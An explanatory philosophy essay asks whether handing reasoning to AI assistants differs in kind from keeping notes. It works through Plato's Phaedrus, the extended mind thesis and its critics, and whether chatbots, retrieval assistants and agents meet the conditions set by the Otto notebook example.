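# Whether delegating thinking to AI differs in kind from using notes and other external memory tools

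## What is being compared, and what would make the difference one of kind?

Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head to reduce the mental work of a task. Shopping lists, diaries and address books are familiar examples. In the 2020s people have also begun to hand AI assistants such as ChatGPT mental work that includes reasoning, judging and forming opinions, often on matters they would once have raised with another person. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether this differs in kind from earlier offloading or is the same habit with a better tool.

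Suppose a woman with a worn knee has to choose between an operation and another six months of physiotherapy. For a year she has kept a notebook recording which nights the pain woke her, which tablets upset her stomach and what the surgeon told her about time off work. She could reread it, compare the two options and decide.

She could instead call a friend who is a nurse. The friend asks how far she can walk and whether anyone could help her at home after an operation, then says that in her place she would try the physiotherapy first.

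Or she could type her situation into an AI assistant and ask what to do. Within seconds she would have a page that sets out both options and recommends physiotherapy.

She may well make the same choice each time, and it may be the right one, but she reaches it in different ways. With the notebook, she did all the comparing herself, and she had written every line she read. The nurse and the assistant each did some of the comparing and made a recommendation. She has also known the nurse for years, and the nurse will hear about it if the advice turns out badly.

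### Storing and delegating

Later papers mostly take their definition of offloading from *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016), which describes it as physical action that changes "the information processing requirements of a task" and so makes the task less demanding. Its examples are tilting the head to look at a rotated image and setting a phone to give a reminder of an appointment. In *For a cognitive boost, offload it*, an interview for the Psychonomic Society, Gilbert gave the plainer example of writing down a shopping list instead of remembering it. The definition is broad enough to cover both opening a notebook and typing a question to an AI assistant, so calling them both offloading does little to settle whether they differ in kind.

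Two narrower terms are more useful here. An external memory tool is a store, such as a notebook or a file, that returns what someone put into it. Delegation is offloading in which the outside system works out the result itself. The woman's notebook is an external memory tool. She delegates when she asks the assistant what to do, and also when she asks the nurse.

The comparison is between uses, not between paper and computers, and one device can have several uses. People delegated sums to pocket calculators long before chatbots existed. And the woman could use the assistant as little more than a store, by pasting in her diary and asking for the date of the first entry.

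Writers also use the word "delegation" differently. In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) reserve it for cases where a person hands over the inquiry but still decides what to believe. In the wider sense, the woman delegates either way, whether she weighs the assistant's recommendation or simply adopts it.

The assistant in the example runs on a large language model, a program that picks up patterns from a very large body of text during training and uses them to write new text in reply to a user. The model writes its page about the knee when the woman asks, whereas a notebook entry exists before anyone looks for it.

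A chatbot is a model with a chat window and other software around it, such as content filters and web access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of the larger system. A basic chatbot only replies with text, while an agent can also take actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines an AI agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, adapt during multi-step tasks, and do things like create files or act on the web, with little or no human oversight. So a chatbot would recommend physiotherapy to the woman, and an agent with access to her email could book the sessions and cancel with the surgeon.

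### Plato's two complaints

People worried about external aids to thought long before computers existed. In Plato's *Phaedrus* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1914), Socrates tells of an Egyptian god, Theuth, who invents letters and presents them to King Thamus as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that people who trust writing will stop exercising their memories, and that Theuth has found "an elixir not of memory, but of reminding". He adds that such people will read many things without instruction and seem to know what they do not.

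Socrates then adds his own complaint, that written words seem intelligent but only repeat themselves when a reader questions them. They reach people who have no interest in them as well as people who understand them, and they need their author to defend them against unfair attacks. The woman's notebook can't answer questions either. If an entry reads "six weeks off work", she cannot find out from it whether the surgeon had desk work in mind.

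An AI assistant does answer questions. She can ask about desk work, ask for reasons, or add that she lives alone and get a different reply. In the Templeton Foundation's *Plato Warned Us About ChatGPT*, the philosopher Elay Shech finds questioning a language model "much more like a Platonic dialogue than static writing", but he still thinks these systems threaten to erode the skills they imitate. AI is therefore as open to Thamus's complaint about memory as writing is, but not to Socrates's complaint about silence.

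Part of that second complaint may survive in another form. *What Socrates might have made of AI generated text* is less hopeful than Shech and focuses on a different point in the dialogue. It argues that Socrates thought writing could only remind people of what they already knew, and that this applies to AI text more than to any other. Later in the *Phaedrus*, Socrates contrasts writing with a kind of speech that can defend itself and knows whom to address, which Phaedrus takes to mean "the living and breathing word of him who knows". An AI assistant's replies have the give and take of such speech, but that doesn't settle whether they come from anyone who knows.

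### Degree and kind

Two things differ in degree when they share a feature and one has more of it. A filing cabinet differs from a notebook in degree because it holds more and takes longer to search. Two things differ in kind when one has a feature that the other lacks and that matters for the purpose at hand. If the feature didn't have to matter, any two objects would differ in kind; a notebook, for example, would differ in kind from an AI assistant merely because it has paper pages.

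If AI differs from notes only in degree, the long history of writing is a fair guide to its effects, and experiments on lists and reminders should predict those effects once researchers adjust for AI's greater reach. If it differs in kind, this evidence could be misleading.

Writers disagree about whether delegating thinking to AI differs in kind from using older tools. Frankel (2025), in *AI may blunt our thinking skills*, places AI users "in one sense" within a millennia-old tradition of offloading, and remarks that Socrates's fears about writing now seem misplaced. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of AI and mathematics practice, reports a contrary view from the philosopher Pritchard and the researchers Shaw and Nave. They hold that generative AI makes possible something "qualitatively different" from handing arithmetic to a calculator, because a person with a calculator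 still controls how the problem gets solved. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call the newer pattern "cognitive surrender", the adoption of an AI's output with minimal scrutiny.

A reader could accept both positions, because Frankel compares what people use the tools for, which is to lighten a mental load, while Pritchard, Shaw and Nave compare who controls the reasoning. Shaw and Nave also allow that AI can supplement a person's thinking as well as supplant it, so even on their account the difference applies only to some uses of AI.

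Accuracy does not determine whether the difference is one of kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI systems could be more accurate than physicians in specific simulated settings but lacked the reliability and consistency that real clinical use requires. That is a good reason for the woman to be careful. But her diary and the nurse's advice can also contain mistakes, and any of the three could become more accurate without becoming a different kind of thing.

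### Five tests

Arguments for a difference in kind tend to rest on one of five features, and it helps to keep them apart.

One test is whether the tool can be part of the user's mind. Thamus assumed that it cannot, and described letters as "external characters which are no part of themselves". In 1998, Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed the extended mind thesis, which holds that things outside the body can be literal parts of a person's mind when they play the right role. If a notebook can qualify and an AI assistant cannot, then the woman who opens her notebook is remembering, while the woman who opens the assistant is consulting something other than herself, and making the assistant faster would not change that. If both qualify, or neither does, there is no difference in kind by this test.

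The origin of the content might matter too. The woman wrote her own notebook, so each entry is something she once noticed or accepted, even if some entries, such as "six weeks off work", began as the surgeon's claims. It may make a difference whether a person first encounters a thought when the tool delivers it, and whether she can trace it to someone who vouches for it. But when Phaedrus accuses Socrates of making up the Egyptian story, Socrates answers that people in earlier times would listen to an oak or a rock, provided it spoke the truth, and he chides Phaedrus for caring who the speaker is. If Socrates is right, origin matters only as a clue to whether the content is true.

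The comparison also depends on what kind of mental work the tool takes over. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) divides a task into operations such as retrieval, comparison, calculation, summary and revision, and looks at who mainly performs each one. In the knee example, recalling when the pain began is one operation, comparing the recovery times is another, and weighing a summer of walking against the risk of complications is a third.

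*Doom Researching* (2026) grades offloading by how deep it goes. In "assistive" offloading, the tool helps with memory or processing but the judgement stays with the person, as when a researcher has an AI convert a unit. "Substitutive" offloading replaces a whole operation, as when the researcher has the AI summarise a body of literature instead of reading and synthesising it. "Disruptive" offloading replaces the reflection by which people direct their own thinking. These grades could all lie on a continuum, so anyone who claims a difference in kind has to identify a break in it. One candidate is the point at which an outside system forms, maintains or revises a person's beliefs, which Guingrich and colleagues call belief offloading.

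Thamus's complaint is about what the tool does to the user's abilities. Some loss would be unsurprising with any aid. Lauren Richmond, a researcher at Stony Brook University, told Frankel that a shopper who writes a list and leaves it at home is worse off than one who had planned to remember the items. AI would differ from notes in kind, rather than in degree, only if it weakened some ability that notes leave alone, such as the ability to weigh one consideration against another, or weakened an ability in a way that notes do not. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* cautions that findings on external storage and memory hold for particular tasks and conditions, and that a person can lose a specific skill without any general decline in mental ability.

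Finally, another party may have a stake in the result. A party's interests can mean what it stands to gain or lose, or what it reliably acts to bring about. A thermostat has interests only in the second sense, since it reliably brings a room to twenty degrees but gains nothing by it. The nurse has interests in both senses. She wants her friend to walk comfortably again, and she would rather not take the blame for a bad outcome. The notebook has no interests, but it could still serve someone else's, for example if a drug company gave away pain diaries with its own advice in the margins. An AI assistant involves two possible parties, the company that runs it and the system itself, and each could have interests in one sense but not the other.

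The five tests need not agree, and the result also depends on whether the assistant is compared with the notebook or the nurse. The assistant might resemble the nurse in the work it takes over, since both give a recommendation, but resemble the notebook in having nothing to lose if the treatment fails. It would then differ in kind from each in one respect, and neither "a better notebook" nor "another adviser" would describe it. How much each difference matters would depend on who is asking. A teacher has most reason to care about abilities, and a regulator about whose interests the recommendation serves.

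## Can a notebook be part of someone's mind?

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) based their case for the extended mind thesis on two examples, a video game and a notebook. Clark was more convinced of the thesis than Chalmers. According to a footnote, their names appear "in order of degree of belief in the central thesis". Clark later wrote long replies to their critics.

### Tetris and the parity principle

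Clark and Chalmers's first example is the video game Tetris, in which shapes fall down a screen and the player turns each one to fit the gaps below. A player can imagine the shape turning, or press a button that turns it on the screen. The researchers David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, whose timings Clark and Chalmers use, calculated that turning a shape 90 degrees on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button. Turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Kirsh and Maglio also found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit at all. They called this an epistemic action, meaning one that changes the world to make thinking easier. Filling a hole in a dam with cement, by contrast, is a merely pragmatic action, because the person only wants the hole filled.

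Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. They think rotating a shape with the implant is clearly as mental as imagining the rotation. The implant and the button do the same computing, so if the implant's work is part of the player's thinking, the button's work should be too. A critic can't simply answer that the button is outside the head, since the dispute is about whether that matters.

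They generalised the point into what Clark later called the parity principle. The principle holds that if some part of the world works as a process that people would readily call cognitive if it went on inside the head, then that part of the world is part of the cognitive process. Someone who does a long multiplication on paper does some of the work in her head and some on the page, and on this view the written working is part of her calculating, even if the ink doesn't behave like brain cells.

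One worry is that the player leaves the button behind when he goes home but takes his brain with him. Clark and Chalmers accept that reliable access matters, but deny that only the brain provides it. An engineer who always carries a slide rule on his belt can count on having it when he needs it. The brain is not perfectly reliable either, since people lose some of its capacities when they sleep or get drunk.

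### Inga and Otto

Turning a shape is a process, so someone could accept the argument so far and still hold that all beliefs are in the head. Clark and Chalmers therefore consider beliefs next. In their example, a woman called Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. She thinks for a moment, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. She already believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Philosophers call a belief "standing" when a person holds it without having it in mind, and "occurrent" while the person has it in mind. At any given moment, most of a person's beliefs are standing ones.

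Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere. He writes down what he learns and looks it up when he needs it. When he hears about the same exhibition, he finds 53rd Street in the notebook and walks there. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto, like Inga, believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, because the entry does for him what a stored memory does for her. They also imagine a Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote "51st Street" by mistake. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street, and they conclude that the two men had different beliefs although their brains were the same.

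Clark reports in *Memento's Revenge* that the most common response to the example is that Otto at first believed only that the address was in his notebook, and came to believe it was 53rd Street when he read the entry. Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step", and he and Chalmers think it takes "one step too many". Inga's walk could be explained the same way, by saying that she believed her memory held the address and then consulted it. Nobody explains it that way, because she uses her memory without forming beliefs about it. Otto uses his notebook just as automatically, all day long, so a belief about the notebook would have to appear in the explanation of almost everything he does, and it would add nothing.

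This argument depends on how Otto treats the notebook. If he stopped at each entry to wonder whether it was out of date, his opinion of the notebook would help to explain what he did next, and the extra step would no longer be idle. Clark and Chalmers therefore list four features of his case:

1. Otto rarely acts on a matter that the notebook covers without consulting it.
2. He can get at the information easily.
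3. He automatically accepts an entry as true when he retrieves it.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and the entry is there because he did.

Clark and Chalmers say that the first three features "certainly play a crucial role" but call the status of the fourth "arguable", since a person can perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. If a neighbour secretly changes 53rd to 51st in Otto's notebook, the new entry has the first three features but lacks the fourth. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would then believe the false address, but they give no firm answer. Clark's later list of conditions includes only the first three.

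Most people rely on their notebooks much less than Otto relies on his. The woman with the worn knee probably opens her diary before appointments and ignores it the rest of the time. If a colleague asked which tablets had upset her stomach, she might say she couldn't remember without checking the diary, whereas Otto would check his notebook first. Clark and Chalmers hold that information is less clearly part of a person's beliefs if the person often acts without consulting it, and that some intermediate cases may have no definite answer. So even if they are right about Otto, it doesn't follow that everyone who keeps notes has an extended mind.

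### Connected to a mind, or part of one?

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is inferring that an object is part of a thinker's mind because it is coupled to the thinker. Two things are coupled when they interact closely and reliably. The paper opens with a joke about this inference, in which Clark is asked why the pencil thought that two plus two made four and answers that it was coupled to the mathematician. Adams and Aizawa point out that the nerve cells that make a muscle contract are coupled to the muscle without being part of it. If they are right, Otto's reliance on his notebook shows only that the notebook affects his thinking.

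In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark replied with a parody about a single nerve cell in a monkey's visual system. It would be absurd to say that the cell thought it saw a spiral because it was coupled to the monkey, but nobody infers that the cell plays no part in the monkey's seeing. Likewise, a pencil or notebook doesn't have to think to be part of a larger system that thinks. Clark also denied that just any connection is enough, and noted that he and Chalmers had spent most of their paper on what kind of connection is required.

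Adams and Aizawa also had an argument that does not depend on the charge of fallacy. They think a process is cognitive because of its own nature, and that it must involve both some content that is not "derived" and the right sorts of causal process. The words in Otto's notebook have derived content because they get their meaning from social convention. Adams and Aizawa hold that a thought about a tree needs no such convention. As for causal processes, human memory shows regular patterns, such as better recall of the first and last items on a list, and they doubt that psychologists will find similar patterns covering people together with notebooks, photo albums and everything else they use to remember. In their earlier paper, *The bounds of cognition* (2001), they accept that minds could extend into the world and deny only that anyone has shown that minds do.

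Clark imagines Martians whose brains store pictures of printed words, which they later recall and read. The words would have derived content, yet he thinks people would accept this storage as part of the Martians' minds. He adds that the brain may contain many different mechanisms, so a mixture of brains and notebooks need not be too varied for a science of the mind. Adams and Aizawa reply that the brain has a limited set of mechanisms, while people can make tools out of anything.

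Clark and Chalmers argued from the role that the notebook entry plays in Otto's reasoning and behaviour. The charge of fallacy would be fair if they had relied only on his connection to the notebook. But their argument persuades only functionalists, who think that a belief is whatever plays the role of a belief. Clark openly accepts this view. Adams and Aizawa think that the inner workings matter as well, though they admit that psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive. The two sides therefore disagree about the notebook because they disagree about what a mind is.

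### Embedded instead of extended

Someone can accept that people depend heavily on notebooks and still hold that the mind is in the head. Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, defends this view, which he calls embedded cognition. He gives the example of a man who wants to speak to his best friend when the two are alone in a room. The man doesn't have to build a detailed mental picture of the room and compare everything in it with his memory of her. He can just look for the only other thing that moves. The room, an example of what is often called scaffolding, makes his task much easier but doesn't become part of him.

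Rupert thinks it is easy to infer wrongly that the mind extends to whatever it depends on. A historian can't fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy in the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion. He argues that if the embedded view explains the same facts about thinking as the extended view, researchers should prefer the embedded view because it departs less from what they already accept. Clark and Chalmers appeal instead to simplicity, saying that mentioning Otto's notebook in every explanation would be redundant.

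Rupert also presents them with a dilemma about past endorsement. In his example, Otto regularly phones directory assistance and always believes the number the operator gives him. The service has the first three features, so it seems to follow that Otto already believes the correct phone number of every stranger in the directory, which is absurd. Requiring past endorsement would avoid this, because Otto has never consciously accepted those numbers. But it would mean that an entry becomes a belief only after Otto has accepted it in the ordinary way, inside his head. Rupert thinks that fits the embedded picture better, in which the notebook is a store that an ordinary mind has filled.

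Clark had suggested that an outside resource must also be personally tailored to its user, which a telephone directory is not. Rupert replies that Clark had not made clear what kind of tailoring would solve the problem without bringing conscious endorsement back in. This objection seems fair, since Otto's notebook suits him largely because he chose what to write in it. Clark and Chalmers had allowed that a belief may depend partly on its history, so long as it depends mainly on how the information works in the present. They can therefore keep the fourth condition, but doing so gives Otto's inner act of acceptance a special importance that their argument had seemed to deny.

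### What Otto can know about himself

In *The Narrow Mind*, Gertler agrees with Clark and Chalmers that Otto's notebook is on a par with his stored memories, but she draws the opposite conclusion, that neither is part of his mind in the strict sense. She counts only his occurrent states, such as his current sensations and the beliefs he has in mind at the moment.

She first argues that the notebook gets Otto to 53rd Street only by giving him the occurrent belief that the museum is there. If Twin Otto, whose notebook says "51st", misread it as "53rd", he would walk to 53rd Street too. So once Otto's occurrent beliefs are fixed, the writing makes no further difference to where he goes. She adds that if stored information could count as directly causing someone's behaviour, a robot that Otto had loaded with his notes might be carrying out Otto's own behaviour whenever those notes made it move.

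Gertler also worries that something plainly external could meet the four conditions. In her example, a woman called Elsa wrongly believes that a demon is good and gives it control of her thoughts. The demon constantly supplies beliefs that she cannot help accepting. She never endorsed them individually, but she agreed in advance to let the demon choose them. Gertler thinks this case meets all four conditions, even though Elsa would wonder whether something outside her was controlling her mind if she began to suspect what was happening. It is doubtful that blanket consent meets the fourth condition, which in Otto's case applied to each entry separately. But if that condition is optional, as Clark and Chalmers suggest, they can't answer Gertler by saying that Elsa's case fails it.

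Gertler also thinks the thesis conflicts with how people know their own minds. Suppose Otto has a twin brother, Ingo, who also has Alzheimer's disease, and the two share a notebook and trust each other's entries. On the extended view, they share some beliefs, and Ingo can find out what Otto believes the same way Otto can, by reading the notebook. Yet most people assume they can know their own beliefs in a way nobody else can. Clark replies that this privacy may be an accident of biology. If scientists found a way to let one person look into another's stored memories, the memories would still belong to the person who formed them. He and Chalmers also accept that one person's beliefs could, in principle, lie partly in another person.

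Clark and Chalmers had anticipated a position like Gertler's and thought it made the self too small, reducing it to "a mere bundle of occurrent states" with little to hold it together over time. Gertler compares those states to cars from one factory, which belong together because they were made there, even though the factory isn't a car. Her view is consistent, but it means accepting that while Inga is thinking about lunch, her knowledge of the museum's address is mental only in a derivative sense. Anyone who wants to count that knowledge as fully part of Inga's mind, but not count Otto's notebook entry as part of his, needs another way to distinguish the two.

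### Memories that change and notebooks that others can alter

One difference between a notebook and biological memory is how recall works. The philosopher Terry Dartnall objected, in correspondence that Clark discusses, that the Otto example treats memory as a set of stored sentences to be read. People partly rebuild a memory each time they recall it, and their mood, their goals and things they have learned since can affect what they remember. Dartnall also gave the example of a man who would not know nuclear physics just because a chip in his head contained a treatise on it, perhaps in a language he couldn't read.

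Clark accepts this account of memory but thinks that what counts is how information guides a person after retrieval. Suppose Otto sees a car accident. An experimenter might trick him into misremembering the colour of the car, but the same trick would not alter a note he made at the time. Whether he relied on his memory or the note, the colour he retrieved would shape his answers and further beliefs in the same way. Clark adds that someone who learns a Latin text by heart without understanding it still has a kind of knowledge.

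Clark's reply is convincing about the moment of retrieval, but it doesn't fully cover what happens between retrievals. He concedes that notebook entries do not merge and reorganise themselves as memories do. The woman with the bad knee might find one morning that she has connected her worst nights with a particular tablet without setting out to compare them, while the same two facts could stay ten pages apart in her diary for a year. Whether this stops the diary entries from counting as beliefs depends on how closely they must behave like memories, and Clark asks for only a rough match.

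Kim Sterelny's objection, which Clark also discusses, is that other people can get at a notebook. Signals inside the body pass between parts that have evolved to cooperate, but a notebook is in a shared space where others can lie, forge and sabotage, so people have learned to check what they find there. Clark compares this checking to a cat that stops and looks hard before crossing a lawn. Sterelny thinks such tools make human thought far more powerful, but he still draws a firm boundary between the thinker and the tools.

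Clark answers that people often don't check. In experiments on "change blindness", viewers of a short film miss large changes to the scene while attending to something else. He thinks this happens because the brain uses the visible world as a reliable memory store and so doesn't keep a copy. Otto treats his notebook the same way. Clark says the notebook would stop being part of Otto's mind if Otto noticed that someone had been altering it and became wary.

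On this account, whether the notebook is part of Otto's mind depends mainly on whether he trusts it, even if a skilful forger has made it unsafe. Clark thinks people's habits of checking are a fairly good guide to how much danger they normally face. That may be true for a notebook in Otto's pocket, but those habits would be a poor guide where the danger was new or hard to see. Sterelny's warning also applies if the thesis is true, since anyone who could write in the notebook could then change Otto's beliefs without touching his brain. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person.

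### Tools that do what the brain cannot

Many of these objections rely on differences between notebooks and brains, but some later defenders of the thesis have built their case on those differences instead of playing them down. In *Enacting Media*, Fingerhut (2021) calls this the "second wave" of the theory, a term he takes from the philosopher John Sutton. Sutton contrasts engrams, the traces that memories leave in the brain, with exograms, which are outside records such as books, pictures and databases. Exograms are stable, and people can rearrange them and easily pass them on. On this version, the mind extends because brain and record complement each other and together achieve what the brain could not alone. Clark had made a similar point when he wrote that external structures "complement our individual cognitive profiles".

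The knee diary fits this version better than the original one. Its owner could count from it the nights the pain woke her in March, whereas her memory would probably give her only a vague impression of a bad month. Dartnall's point that notebook entries stay fixed is no longer a problem, since the entries are useful because they don't change.

Complementarity does not settle whether the diary is part of her mind. Rupert could agree that the diary does something her brain can't and still call it excellent scaffolding. Fingerhut notes that the old challenge remains, since an outside record might cause a cognitive process without being part of it. He thinks a promising answer is to count the continuous two-way influence between a person and her surroundings as part of the process. But defenders of complementarity have also given up some of the original argument, which inferred from the likeness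 between Otto and Inga that Otto has the same belief. They need a new reason to say that the woman and her diary make up one mind, and not just that she has a good diary.

Miłkowski, Clowes and colleagues (2018), in *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, doubt that researchers should spend much effort on such yes-or-no questions. They would rather explain how the parts of a system, inside and outside the body, work together to produce a particular result. Someone who rejects the extended mind thesis, and so places both the notebook and the AI assistant outside the woman's mind, can do this too by asking which of them compared the treatments, whether the woman would notice a wrong entry or a wrong recommendation, and what she could still work out if she lost either one. Whether or not Otto's notebook is part of his mind, he would struggle to find the museum without it, and a thief who took it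 would do him serious harm.

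## Does an AI assistant pass the test that the notebook passes?

Clark and Chalmers designed their four conditions for a paper notebook, which stays the same until somebody writes in it. AI systems vary much more. Suppose the woman with the worn knee could use any of three systems. The first is a chatbot that keeps no memory between conversations. The second is an assistant that stores her pain diary, finds entries for her and summarises them. The third is an agent that reads her email and books physiotherapy sessions without asking her each time.

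Even if she relied on each of them as heavily as Otto relies on his notebook, they would not do equally well:

| Otto's condition | Chatbot without memory | Assistant with her diary | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| She rarely acts without consulting it | Can pass, topic by topic | Can pass | Doubtful, since it often acts before she consults it |
| She can easily get at the information | Doubtful, since no entry exists until she asks | Passes when the search finds the entry | Passes for its records, less clearly for its reasons |
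| She accepts the information automatically | Depends on her | Depends on her | Often passes, since she may see only the result |
| She accepted it at an earlier time | Fails | Passes for her entries, fails for new conclusions | Passes for her instructions, fails for its choices |

### Consulting it and getting at the information

Otto's notebook covers a limited range of topics, such as addresses, and he consults it on nearly all of them. A chatbot will answer questions about almost anything, so nobody consults it on every topic it covers. It makes more sense to apply the first condition topic by topic. The woman might meet it for her knee, if she never changes a tablet or an exercise without asking the chatbot, but not for cooking. Having the chatbot on her phone isn't enough. Smart (2017), in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, quotes Clark's remark that buying the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*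 and storing it in his garage would not mean that he knew all the facts in it.

Smart also points out that carrying a phone is different from carrying information. Otto's entries go wherever his notebook goes, but a phone without a connection can't show a web page or reach a chatbot that runs on a company's computers. With a good connection, the woman can get an answer within seconds, so the chatbot seems to meet the second condition easily.

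But the chatbot has no answer stored before she asks, whereas Otto's notebook contained "53rd Street" before he opened it. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025) explain that a language model gives each possible next word a probability, picks one of the likelier ones and repeats. She could therefore ask the same question twice and get two different recommendations.

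A chatbot might still extend the woman's ability to compare treatments without adding to her beliefs, just as someone can have the ability to multiply 17 by 24 in her head without already believing that the answer is 408. The chatbot would then be more like the button in Tetris than like the notebook, although the button only turned the shape, and the player still had to judge whether it fitted.

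### What she has already accepted

The chatbot clearly fails the fourth condition. When it recommends physiotherapy, the woman sees the recommendation for the first time, so she can't have accepted it earlier. An assistant that returns her diary entries word for word does as well on this condition as the diary did.

A defender of the thesis could drop the fourth condition, as Clark's later list does, so that the chatbot qualifies. But then Rupert's problem, that Otto would already believe every number in the telephone directory, would return in a worse form. A user who always trusted a chatbot would already believe anything it would tell her, even on subjects she had never heard of, and perhaps two conflicting answers at once.

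Whether the assistant passes the test depends on how it finds and uses the diary. One common method is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a store of documents and passes what it finds to a language model. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) built such a system, Digital Andy, from 58 of Clark's publications and describe it in *ChatGPT, extended*. They cut the texts into pieces and used a program to turn each piece into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When someone asks a question, an app converts the question in the same way, finds the pieces with the closest numbers and puts them into a prompt along with the question. The model then answers from that prompt.

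An AI assistant does not always retrieve a stored fact. The system answered a question about Clark's cat, Lolo, correctly when the stored text was split into paragraphs but failed when it was split into whole sections, because the mention of the cat got lost in the longer text. The woman's assistant could miss a diary entry for the same reason. She might then conclude that a tablet had never upset her stomach, although she had written down that it had.

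Smart and colleagues also switched off the search and told the model to answer as Clark. It could still explain who Otto was, probably because its training data had included Clark's work. They think this overlap between training data and retrieved text doesn't undermine the claim that a system is extended, provided the model actually uses the retrieved text. The overlap matters more for the woman. If she asks how long she will be off work and the assistant answers "six weeks", the figure may come from her note of what the surgeon told her or from other people's writing about knee operations. She had previously accepted only the surgeon's figure, and she can't tell which source the answer came from unless the assistant shows her the entry.

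Smart and colleagues asked whether the documents extend the model, not its user. They answer no, because the app starts each search, whereas Otto opens his own notebook. According to a footnote, this is the lead author's view, and the three do not all agree on how much it matters. They also discuss a variant in which a man called George looks things up for Otto. They think Otto's beliefs could perhaps still extend to the stored information if George acted on Otto's requests or anticipated his needs. An assistant that fetches diary entries is much like George. On this reasoning, letting it do the search would not by itself stop the diary from being part of the woman's mind.

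The assistant can also draw conclusions from the entries it retrieves. It might report that her worst nights came after days on a particular tablet, a connection she never wrote down. She had accepted every entry behind that conclusion, but not the conclusion itself. The connection would have been a new belief even if she had made it in her own head, so the fourth condition is right to exclude it from what she already believed. But here the assistant drew the inference, which makes this delegation even though all the material was hers.

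The same distinction applies to the instructions she gave the agent and the choices it makes for her. If she told it never to book a session before ten, that rule passes the test, but the agent's choice of one clinic over another does not. She agreed in advance to let it choose, but that is the kind of blanket consent that Elsa gave the demon in Gertler's example.

### Trusting it or checking it

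Clark's later wording of the third condition, which Smart quotes, adds that a person should trust what she retrieves about as much as a clear memory. She should not usually examine it critically, the way she would examine other people's opinions.

Some users do treat AI answers like this, as Shaw and Nave's phrase "cognitive surrender" suggests. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), Margondai, Rader and colleagues argue that they shouldn't. Among other evidence, they cite a 2024 study by Xiong and colleagues in which language models' stated confidence was mostly between 80 and 100 per cent, whether or not their answers were right. Margondai and colleagues conclude that a well-used language model is "consulted, not extended".

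They call this a tension, but it can also be put as a dilemma. If the woman accepts the assistant's answers automatically, she meets the third condition but relies on the assistant unwisely. If she checks them, she relies on it sensibly but treats it as an adviser. She seems unable to both extend her mind with the assistant and rely on it sensibly.

People face the same choice with biological memory. They often misremember things confidently, so accepting every memory automatically is a bad policy too. When someone goes back to see whether she really locked the door, nobody thinks that her memory of locking it has stopped being part of her mind. If a memory can be checked and still be part of the mind, the parity principle suggests that the same should be true of a notebook or an assistant. Clark holds that the notebook would stop being part of Otto's mind if he became wary of it, which is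 a stricter test than memory has to pass. A critic could reply that memories are mental for some other reason, such as being in the head, but that would mean trust isn't what makes them part of the mind.

Otto mostly escapes the dilemma. He wrote the entries when he had good reason to accept them, so he can reasonably trust them without checking. The dilemma would apply to him only if he had been careless or someone had tampered with the pages. It therefore depends on how reliable the source is, and a chatbot that deserved as much trust as a clear memory would also escape it. But greater accuracy would not help the chatbot meet the fourth condition, because its answers would still be new to the user.

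There is also a middle ground between trusting everything and checking everything. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, describe a taxi driver who always has an AI navigation app on and doesn't question it while all seems to be going well. This is reasonable, because a driver can see when a road is closed. The woman could accept dates from her diary without checking them, but check anything about doses. A recommendation to put off surgery is harder to treat this way, because months might pass before she saw any sign that it was wrong.

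The dilemma also doesn't rule out that AI extends a careless user's mind. Clark and Chalmers count the false address in Twin Otto's notebook as his belief. Under their thesis, AI would then, oddly, be part of a careless user's mind but not a careful user's.

### Extenders and independent systems

Margondai and colleagues prefer the idea of an "AI extender", which doesn't require automatic acceptance. José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold proposed it in 2019 and returned to it in 2022. As Telakivi and colleagues explain it, an AI extender gives its user a new cognitive ability, but only the person and the device together are autonomous. Hernández-Orallo and Vold write A[E] for a person, A, extended by a device, E, and A+E for two parties that work together. The taxi driver and her app are a case of A[E]. She has become very good at getting around the city, but would have almost no navigation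 skills without the app.

Vold thinks that the more autonomous a system is, the less sense it makes to call it an extension of someone's mind. Nyholm (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement*, gives a fully automated car as an extreme example of such autonomy. He also reports a talk in which Chalmers, one of the two philosophers who argued that Otto's notebook extends his mind, said that ChatGPT might operate too independently to extend its users' minds.

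By this measure, the assistant that fetches diary entries does best, because it does little without the woman. The chatbot waits for her question but then writes the whole page. The agent looks most like A+E, since it keeps working while she sleeps. If it started every task and only occasionally asked for her approval, it would be consulting her.

The idea of an AI extender avoids the endorsement dilemma, but such a tool may extend what a user can do without extending what she believes. This is because a user who stops to question an answer, unlike Otto, has an opinion of it that helps to explain what she does next.

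Whether it makes her more capable in her own right is a further question. Nyholm approaches it through the March 2016 match in which DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in four out of five games of Go. A DeepMind employee sat at the board and placed the stones where the program recommended. If AlphaGo had been part of this man's mind, he would have become better at Go than Lee Sedol. If the program was too independent to be part of his mind, Nyholm suggests, the man only behaved as if he had become better, and was in that respect "artificially intelligent".

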